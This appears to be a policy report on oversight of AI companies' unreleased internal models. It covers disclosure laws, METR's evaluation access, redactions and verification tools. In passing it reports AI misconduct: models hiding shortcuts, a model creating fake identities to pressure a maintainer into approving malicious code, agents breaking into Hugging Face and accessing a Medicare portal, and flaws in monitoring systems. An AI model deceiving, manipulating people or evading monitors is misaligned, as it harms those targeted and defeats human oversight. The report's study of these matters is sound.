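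For internal models, the company instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for these summaries. OES may show them only to staff who need to see them, and the public can't get them through a records request. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports and staff complaints to other parts of government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. The law doesn't directly order a company to assess each internal model. That duty comes from the company's own plan, so a vague plan may produce little to summarise.

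An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to disclose more to the public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents. They dropped public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models and made the summaries confidential. They also dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In September 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year, or $1 million about every eight minutes.

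Companies must also report critical safety incidents to OES within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's files counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign government stole an unreleased model, as Acharya and Delaney worry could happen, this provision wouldn't require the developer to tell California until someone was hurt or killed. The OpenAI agent's access to Australia's Medicare portal probably wouldn't have qualified either, because nobody has reported any injury or damage on the required scale.

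A company must report a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is injured, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Early versions of Mythos Preview that seemingly hid their reckless shortcuts come close to meeting these conditions, though Anthropic could argue that the added danger was too small. The public can't check whether the company reported them, because incident reports are confidential too. From January 2027, OES must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report that anonymises and combines the details of incidents.

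### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

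The final version of New York's RAISE Act is close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the legislature adopted the same $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties tenfold, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The law firm Davis Polk points out one stricter rule, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, identify another, which requires large developers to register with the state's Department of Financial Services and renew the registration every two years.

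The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most powerful models can comply with the Act. Companies that sign the Code agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before it goes on sale, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. They also send regulators a detailed report on each model they place on the market. Kwon and Casper find that for an internal model, regulators mostly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

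| Regime | Main duties for internal models | Recipient | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Follow a published plan; summarise risk assessments, normally every three months; report critical incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | The plan; combined figures on incidents from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Much the same, with a 72-hour deadline for incidents and registration every two years | Department of Financial Services | The plan |
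| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Keep a risk framework for the model's whole life; report serious incidents | EU regulators | Summaries, where publication is needed to assess or reduce a risk |

### Three weaknesses

Kwon and Casper argue that these laws have three weaknesses for internal models: it's unclear which uses they cover, they require checks at fixed points although the systems keep changing, and regulators can't find out for themselves which systems exist.

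It is unclear how far the EU's AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market. Under an explanatory passage in the Act, this includes cases where the developer builds the model into an AI system and puts that system into service, which can mean supplying it for the company's own use. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most internal models that do real work, because staff have to connect them to code and other tools. They don't think the exemption for scientific research applies to a company that uses a model to build its next product.

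However, they also say that regulators don't receive detailed reports on internal models, because companies owe those reports only for models placed on the market. It's hard to see how both claims can be right. If the explanatory passage treats an internal model as placed on the market, the company arguably owes a report on it; otherwise, the rules may not cover the model at all. Until a regulator or court decides, a company has reason to prefer the interpretation under which it has fewer duties. An American company might also avoid the question by keeping the model out of its European offices.

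California's quarterly summaries partly address the second weakness. But a company can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools every week, and it decides for itself which changes are big enough to require a new disclosure. At their recent pace, Anthropic's models could gain about 7 points on the company's capability index between summaries, and the index wouldn't show every important change. For example, a model becomes more dangerous when its developer lets it run code without approval, even if its scores stay the same.

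New York has done the most to address the third weakness. Its officials will at least have a list of the companies its law covers, while California has to work this out for itself. But companies register themselves, not their models. If a developer had an unreleased model as good as Model 2 and had never mentioned it, New York would have the company's name, its published plan and its own quarterly summary. With a public model, customer complaints or researchers' tests might reveal an omission from the summary, but an internal model has no customers. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules. If that power extends to internal models, requiring companies to list them would help a lot.

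A power to demand information doesn't solve this by itself. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy ask developers for code, training data and the models themselves. But officials would have to know whom to ask, and the bill's main sanction, a ban on releasing the model, would not deter a company that wants to keep it internal. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

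Supporters of California's approach see it as unfinished. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and government bodies then verify what the companies say. The report acknowledges that California still has to improve its ability to evaluate models and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. For internal models, there is so far much more trust than verification, because Kwon and Casper found that neither state's law provides an independent way to check a company's summary. California will also have to compete with the companies for staff who can read these documents critically. One of the Carnegie report's writers now works at OES, but another has joined Anthropic and one of the report's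 advisers has joined OpenAI.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen to rely on voluntary promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives the pact's other title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and describes the policy as self-regulation.

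The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The five commitments set no date for the auditors to start or finish their work, and do not require the companies to publish what the auditors find.

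Breaking a voluntary promise isn't in itself illegal, though the administration could criticise the company or push for the "laws or regulations" that the Accord vaguely mentions. But the promise can have some indirect legal force. If a company falsely said it had completed an audit, it might be deceiving its customers, and in California it might be making an illegal misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Admitting that it had missed the deadline would carry less legal risk.

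Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei's description seems more accurate, because the promises are mostly to set up arrangements, and it will take months to tell whether they reveal anything.

### Subpoenas and share offerings

A government can also compel companies to hand over documents. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

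The FTC investigates unfair and deceptive practices, so it is well placed to compare a company's public statements about safety with its internal records. Its authority over a model that no consumer has used is less clear, unless the model has harmed people outside the company. The agency generally keeps the documents it obtains in an investigation confidential, and the public may learn their contents only if the investigation ends in a lawsuit or a settlement.

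The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. One advantage is that a congressional committee can publish what it receives. It also doesn't have to suspect anyone of deceiving consumers, as long as it is investigating a subject on which Congress could pass a law. An obvious target would be the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment of how fast its models are improving. But if Anthropic is right that this evidence could help other developers go faster, publishing it would do the damage that the redactions were meant to prevent. Committee members could read it in private and publish only their conclusions, but the public would then have to trust politicians instead of the company. A company can also fight a subpoena in court for months, and by then the evidence may describe outdated models.

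In August, Anthropic told the public that it had not yet reached an early-warning threshold. In its amended securities filing of 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, the company told investors, without being subpoenaed, that it had met that threshold.

Securities law gave Anthropic a strong reason to be careful. A company that sells shares to the public is liable to the buyers if its offering documents mislead them by leaving out something important, even by honest mistake. SB 53 is less strict because it makes an exception for misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Securities law may not fully explain the disclosure, though. Five days before the amended filing, METR had said that the July models might already have crossed the threshold, so Anthropic could hardly have stayed silent.

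Fortune reported that the filing also revealed who controls Anthropic. Its seven cofounders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the choice of most board members. Outsiders can learn more from this than from any benchmark about who could overrule a decision to keep using a dangerous internal model. The filing's warnings are less useful because companies list every danger they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Basu cites a Reuters report that a leaked draft mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" alongside a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, but readers can learn little about any particular model from such a warning.

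Investor law can't replace a safety law because it requires companies to disclose what matters to shareholders, and a danger to other people may not affect the share price. Google and Meta have been listed for years, but they are so large that one unreleased model may not count as important to their investors. OpenAI has postponed its own share offering, so it doesn't yet face the same duties as Anthropic.

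### What staff may disclose

SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger, or using contracts to stop them from reporting it. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken this law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. An employee who wins a case can recover legal fees.

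This partly meets the Right to Warn signatories' 2024 request, because an employee can report a catastrophic danger that doesn't break any law. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. It may not protect an engineer who trains models and notices that an unreleased one is hiding its mistakes, because handling safety incidents isn't part of the engineer's job. California's older whistleblower law covers employees more generally, but only if they have reasonable cause to think that someone has broken a law, and having a model that hides its mistakes isn't obviously illegal.

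SB 53 also does not protect someone who talks to a reporter. It protects only disclosures to officials and managers, who may never pass the information on. Most of what the public has learned from staff about unreleased models came through the press, including the warnings that more than two dozen people gave Mills.

Whistleblower protection varies by jurisdiction. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower provisions like California's in New York's RAISE Act. The EU's general whistleblower directive, which the AI Act applies to breaches of its own rules, is broader. It covers contractors and can protect someone who goes public if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. In the United States, securities rules also bar companies from stopping staff who want to report possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An Anthropic employee who thought the company had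 misled investors about a model could report it there.

Confidentiality agreements still deter employees because these laws override them only for particular reports to particular recipients. Before speaking, an employee has to judge whether the danger is specific and substantial enough, whether their job qualifies and whether the recipient is on the list. They may need advice from a lawyer who isn't allowed to see the evidence. An employee who judges wrongly could lose their career and, if their agreement allows it, a great deal of equity (Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million). Staying silent avoids these risks, so some employees will keep quiet even when the law would have protected them.

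### Does telling officials help the public?

The summaries on internal use that California receives under SB 53 are confidential, so they can't help voters decide whether to worry about an unreleased model. This secrecy fits poorly with the California Legislature's stated reasons for passing the law, which include the public's need for timely and accurate information and the benefits to public trust of knowing more about what advanced AI can do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that even the disclosures the law makes public are insufficient.

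Officials can misuse private information as well as neglect it. In June, the White House barred foreigners from using Anthropic's models. Outsiders couldn't examine the warning behind the order, so they couldn't tell whether the order was a sensible precaution or retaliation.

The best argument for confidentiality is that companies are more candid in private. In August Anthropic gave METR a more candid account of its research speed-up than the sentence it published. If California published every summary, companies might make them all as guarded as that sentence, and officials would learn less without the public learning much more.

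Private reports can still make companies more honest in public ones if somebody compares the two. A company that expected the Attorney General to read both would have a reason to keep them consistent, because SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The August sentence would be a hard case, since Anthropic could say that it accurately reported its best estimate. But the Attorney General could at least ask why the company hadn't told the public how uncertain that estimate was. Under SB 53 as it stands, this comparison may never happen, because the Attorney General enforces the law but the summaries go to OES, which must restrict who sees them.

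California could also publish a few facts from the summaries. Every quarter, OES might report how many developers were using a model much stronger than anything they sold, and how many thought they might be close to one of their own danger thresholds. Neither number would help a thief or reveal a training method. Because there are so few large developers, readers could sometimes guess which company a number referred to, and companies would object. The yearly report that SB 53 already requires covers incidents but not internal use, so the legislature would probably have to amend the law first.

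## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

When a company sends California a summary of the risks from its internal models, officials have no independent way to check it, but an outside evaluator working inside the company might. How much the public learns from the evaluator depends on what they can use and read, what the company lets them publish, and whether they can risk displeasing it.

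### What each kind of access can establish

Evaluators with the least access type requests and read the answers, as customers do. The answers can show that a model is able to do something, such as find a flaw in a program. They are much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may be refusing a task it could do, and a thief or an employee could run it without the safeguards that make it refuse. Companies also tend to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from customers, so an evaluator may not notice that the model got a right answer by cheating.

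A helpful-only version of a model rarely refuses requests, which lets an evaluator measure what the model would do for a criminal who stole it. An evaluator who can also read the model's full reasoning may find plans to deceive someone, or remarks that the task is probably a test. Even with this access, the results might understate the model's abilities because the evaluator had no time to write better supporting software. The model might also behave well only because it has detected the test.

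An evaluator who has the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, can train the model a little more to see whether that brings out an ability it seemed to lack. They can also examine its internal activity for signs of information that its answers leave out. Researchers still can't interpret that activity reliably, so even this wouldn't prove that the answers left nothing out. Companies are understandably reluctant to share the weights, because they are also what a thief would most like to steal.

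Evaluators also need the company's records and time with its staff, because none of these tests shows what the company does with the model. Records also help evaluators find misbehaviour that is too rare to turn up in a test. If a model does something reckless once in 10,000 tasks, an evaluator who runs 300 tests has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing it. If employees give the model 100,000 tasks a day, it will happen about ten times a day, and the logs should contain examples. Someone still has to look for them, which Anthropic was slow to do when its models got unintended internet access.

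An evaluator who reads a company's records but never uses the model relies on the company to have measured the right things. METR seems to have been in this position at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

### From short tests to desks in the office

METR began as a team within another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. It couldn't train the model further and didn't get the final version. METR later said that all its early work was done under confidentiality agreements and that it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

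Governments then set up their own institutes to test models, Britain in November 2023 and the United States soon after. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release, and later that year the two institutes jointly tested o1 and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models were about to go on sale, so the governments learned little from the tests about models that the companies did not plan to release.

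Testers now let models act by themselves for longer, which reveals more but also creates risks. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the British institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code. The person maintained a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. It cannot require companies to take part in such tests, and Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September.

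METR's access grew mainly through Anthropic's risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see exactly what would be hidden from the public. METR warned at the time that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's description of the project. METR asked what AI agents could do to harm the company that runs them, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. It wrote a private report for each company and a public one covering all four.

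METR has also attacked the systems that companies use to watch their own agents. Its *Updates* page describes a three-week exercise at OpenAI in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, the findings apply to the system as it was on and before 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this. Such an exercise is more informative than a company's description of its monitor, but the results go out of date as soon as the company changes the system, and only a return visit can show whether the change helped.

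On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have desks in Anthropic's offices and use company equipment and internal tools.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly six months of work for one person. METR held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it received, which covered the main stages of training, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, the company's analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. METR also saw figures on staff numbers and AI use, and the private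 version of the August risk report.

Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic decided which non-public facts could be published.

Commentators differ on whether METR also used the unreleased models. Lorica writes that it did not have unrestricted access to them, which could mean that it had some. Brinsa writes that METR neither requested nor received access to try them. METR's list includes scores for internal models but not the models themselves, which supports Brinsa's account. The confusion is understandable because METR had tested internal models for its earlier report on the four companies, and Anthropic announced the employee-like access two weeks before this assessment ended. If Brinsa is right, METR based its estimate on Anthropic's own scores and did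 not repeat the tests.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. In a year, Anthropic would make about 16 months' worth of progress at 1.3 times its former pace, or three years' worth at 3 times.

The figure of two is a judgement based on everything METR saw. The best public support for it is the estimate of 1.9 from Anthropic's capability index, but the 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty about which models belong in the calculation. When METR tried other reasonable assumptions, including about how the difficulty of the tasks varies, it got estimates from 1.1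 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. Someone with only the index could reasonably think the acceleration was small, so METR's preference for two presumably rests largely on evidence it couldn't publish.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about AI's share. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers reported "signs of life". It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

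Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, calculated what a doubling would imply about individual researchers. As Cotra explains, a company improves its models by finding better methods and by using more computing power in training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, and only labour increases, then

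*speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labour)*

so researchers would have to work between 2² and 3², or 4 to 9, times as fast. Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Her result is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in their Slack polls. But she chose the assumptions partly for simplicity, and the calculation requires AI to be responsible for most of the acceleration. METR's reasons for believing that are among the things Anthropic removed.

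Some outsiders relied on METR's conclusions anyway. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought its forecasts forward five days after METR published. The forecasters took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put events five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. (If 80 per cent of a doubling means 2 to the power of 0.8, the answer is about 1.74.) They were forecasting when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50 per cent chance before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They made this large change partly because of a guess about AI's share that they could not check.

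### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could cut any non-public information from METR's text without METR's agreement. In return, METR could say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The cuts included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR couldn't describe some of the cuts clearly without revealing what had been removed.

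METR's right to point out the gaps is valuable because a company can normally hide an unwelcome result when outsiders don't know that it exists. Here outsiders know that the evidence exists, roughly what it concerns, and that METR took it into account, but they don't know how strong it is. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, so a different team might have reached a different conclusion from the same data. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

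Anthropic said the cuts were meant to keep other developers from speeding up. This is plausible for the missing items. A rival could use the rate at which Anthropic's methods were improving to estimate how much it could gain from better methods of its own, and could use the bottlenecks to decide where to spend its money. METR reported this explanation without endorsing it. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer cuts but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all.

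Anthropic could still have let METR disclose something less revealing, such as how many separate indicators it examined and how many pointed to a more than twofold speed-up. Readers could then have told whether METR's conclusion depended on one striking result or on many that agreed, and the counts would probably have been of little use to a competitor.

METR has worked under several different sets of terms.

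| Project | What METR could examine | What the companies could change |
|---|---|---|
| Report on four companies, 2026 | Internal models with their reasoning; non-public evidence | They chose which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control |
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, published 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could cut any part or veto publication |
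| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, published 5 November 2026 | Internal data, interviews and the private risk report | Anthropic could cut non-public information, but METR could say so |
| Employee-like access, announced 15 October 2026 | Internal tools, in Anthropic's offices | Anthropic can require cuts to certain sensitive findings |

Anthropic didn't use its veto over the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company made no redactions, and that METR responded to its comments by changing some wording and methodology but no conclusions. The veto was still worse for the public than the arrangement behind the heavily cut November assessment, whose readers can at least see that something is missing. If Anthropic had vetoed the October review, the public might never have learned that METR wrote it.

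A veto also makes favourable reviews less informative. Suppose a company commissions five reviews and blocks the three that criticise it. The public sees two positive reviews by independent experts and assumes that experts approve. The leaderboard variants raise the same problem, and it could arise even if every reviewer were honest.

### Evidence or verdicts

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published six weeks before METR's assessment, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra thinks it is too early for them to "verify" or "audit" what companies say, though much of the discussion of evaluators is about doing so. In her view, companies' claims about whether they might lose control of their models are too vague to prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. She argues that evaluators should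 instead act more like scientists, thinking of ways the danger could arise and looking for evidence. If they published that evidence, readers would have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but not that they had judged every difficult question correctly.

She expects three benefits from publication. First, companies would learn from each other how to train and monitor models safely, in enough detail to try the methods themselves. They already study one another's system cards for this, but the cards leave out too much. Companies could in theory exchange the information privately, but people have tried that and found it very difficult. Second, scientists who don't work for an AI company could take part. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but have much less to gain from faster development, so they would probably want stricter standards. Third, other experts could judge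 the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

The case for confidential audits draws on financial auditing, where investors rely on a short opinion signed by an accountant who has read the company's invoices. Companies can be frank with someone who won't publish their secrets, as Anthropic was with METR in August, without revealing anything useful to competitors. An investigator who had to publish everything might see much less.

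But the accountant's opinion is useful because accounting has detailed rules, and accountants broadly agree on what counts as breaking them. AI evaluators have no comparable rules or agreement. A verdict alone can also leave out a lot, as METR's review of the February risk report shows. METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's rating of "very low" for the risk from automated research, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Someone who saw only the verdict would have concluded that Anthropic's reasoning was sound.

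Cotra points to METR's investigation of the hack in which AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face as a good attempt at what she has in mind. In a report dated 26 August, METR examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. In July it had published an outline of what outside investigators should ask after an AI agent misbehaves, what access they might need, and how they should share their findings. METR described its methods in an appendix but did not publish its code or prompts. Cotra thinks anyone who reads the report carefully can interpret the incident about as well as she can. In September METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony about it to the US Senate.

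Companies can be open in this way about an incident more easily than about their rate of progress. The incident is over, and a record of what the agents did to someone else's computers probably contains little that would help a rival train a better model. The victim presumably has records too, so the AI company doesn't control all the evidence. Investigators may still have to leave out flaws that nobody has fixed.

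Cotra's first benefit is also strongest for evidence about safety measures and incidents, and weakest for the evidence that Anthropic removed. If a company publishes exactly how it catches a misbehaving model, its competitors may copy the method, which makes everyone safer. But they may also copy published details of how AI speeds up its research, which Anthropic says it wants to prevent. Cotra allows for redactions of this sort. A reasonable compromise would be for evaluators to publish their safety evidence in full unless the company can name a specific harm, and for a second team to examine confidential evidence about progress independently. If both teams estimated that AI roughly doubles the speed of research, readers would have less need to trust METR's judgement.

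### Independence

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but the company gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing data. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can probably afford to lose a client.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Based on its disclosures, METR meets the financial conditions. But it needs Anthropic's permission to study the company's internal data, and it noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR criticised the redactions anyway, which is some evidence of independence, though readers can't know what it would have written if its access weren't at risk.

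Anthropic also narrowed the investigation midway. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached a conclusion. The company may have had a good reason, but the question matters a great deal for judging whether its actions match its statements about safety. METR disclosed the change, so the public at least knows that the question has no independent answer.

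Personal ties are another concern. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Critics also point to about $1.5 million in grants that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave the Alignment Research Center in 2022, when METR was part of the centre. Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, a cofounder of Anthropic. Grants that old are weak evidence of bias today, and METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence against bias. But the field is small, and the companies often want to hire people who have the skills to evaluate a leading model.

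More evaluators would help, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It has held early discussions with Hugging Face, whose head of policy, Irene Solaiman, thinks access matters but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests, EconoTimes reports. But Accenture earns money by helping other companies adopt AI, so it may care more than METR about staying on good terms with an AI supplier.

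The company picks its own evaluators. It can get lenient reports without asking for them, by inviting back only the evaluators whose reports it finds acceptable. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House Accord will have the same weakness. A government or an independent body could instead choose the evaluators and pay them from a fund that all the companies pay into. It could also fix the length and scope of each visit in advance, so that a company couldn't drop a question partway through without an outsider's consent.

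Evaluators also create a security risk. In a security update, METR (2026) described two incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. If a dozen evaluators each held the secrets of several AI companies, a thief could target the least careful one. Having evaluators work at company desks on company equipment reduces this risk but lets the company see more of what they are doing.

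### The same models for outside researchers

Evaluators may also need to use an unreleased model in their own work. If Anthropic's staff are several times faster with their best internal model, outsiders who have only public models will fall behind in checking the company's work, however many documents they can read. METR assigned two and a half people to try to understand Anthropic while the company's research was speeding up. Buck Shlegeris's estimate of 2.5 months does not include the advantage staff get from using the internal model.

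There is a good argument for giving selected outside researchers the same models as employees, on the same day and with a similar allowance of computing power. The researchers could use the models to study safety or to look for mistakes in the company's risk reports. They could also test the models directly, so claims about an internal model would no longer depend on the company's own scores. Several groups could repeat the same test, which would partly meet Solaiman's concern. None of them would need to see the training methods that Anthropic most wants to protect.

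A company could reasonably object that a careless researcher might let someone else use a model that is unusually good at hacking, or that a rival might learn something by training its own model on the model's answers. Each extra user makes both more likely. The company could reduce these risks by admitting only a few dozen people, recording what they do and requiring them to work on its computers. Anthropic accepted similar risks for its own purposes when it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations for defensive security work.

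Researchers with equal access to the models would still not know how many chips the company devotes to safety, which code its models change without review, or what its monitors have missed. METR's team at Anthropic may soon have access to both the models and this kind of information. If so, the team could run tests of its choosing on an internal model and compare the results with the scores in the company's records, which it doesn't appear to have done for the November assessment.

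## Technical ways to check a claim without exposing the model

Every evaluator who works inside an AI company might leak its secrets, and the public has to take the evaluator's word for what the evidence shows. For some questions, a computer can instead run an agreed test on the hidden model and release the result with evidence that it ran the right test, so no outsider needs to see the secrets.

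*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this aim structured transparency. A system achieves it by enforcing rules about who can know what, when, and what they can do with the knowledge. A secret ballot is an old example, because it lets everyone learn the totals without learning how their neighbours voted.

Ordinary sharing doesn't let a company prove a claim without exposing the model, for three reasons. First, someone who receives a file can copy it and use it for anything, which is a serious problem when the file is a model worth billions of dollars. Second, it is hard to share one fact without revealing others. A driver's licence proves that its owner is old enough to enter a bar, but it also reveals their name and address, and a date of birth cut out of the card would not be accepted as proof. Third, the usual remedy is to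 let a trusted auditor see everything, but someone then has to oversee the auditor.

Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts, which they illustrate with a letter:

- Input privacy lets people handle information without seeing it, as the post office does with a sealed envelope.
- Output privacy stops the recipient from working out more than the sender meant to reveal. The writer of a letter achieves this by leaving out sensitive details.
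- Input verification shows where the information came from, like a signature.
- Output verification shows that nobody tampered with the information while handling it, like a wax seal.
- Flow governance settles who can change the arrangement. Here the letter travels in a safe, and only the recipient knows the combination.

Several tools from cryptography and chip design reduce the conflict between privacy and verification. Without them, checking a claim can require seeing private information, just as a tax inspector has to read a company's accounts to check them.

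### Five tools

A *cryptographic commitment* fixes a secret without revealing it. A standard program turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A company can publish the hash today and the file next year, and anyone can then check that they match. If the secret is short, such as "yes" or "no", the company has to add a long random number before hashing it. Otherwise readers could hash both words and see which one matches.

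A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a chip that runs a program the chip's owner can't read or alter. The chip encrypts the program's memory, takes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider checks the signature, a step called attestation, and then sends data that only that program can decrypt. The outsider still has to trust the manufacturer.

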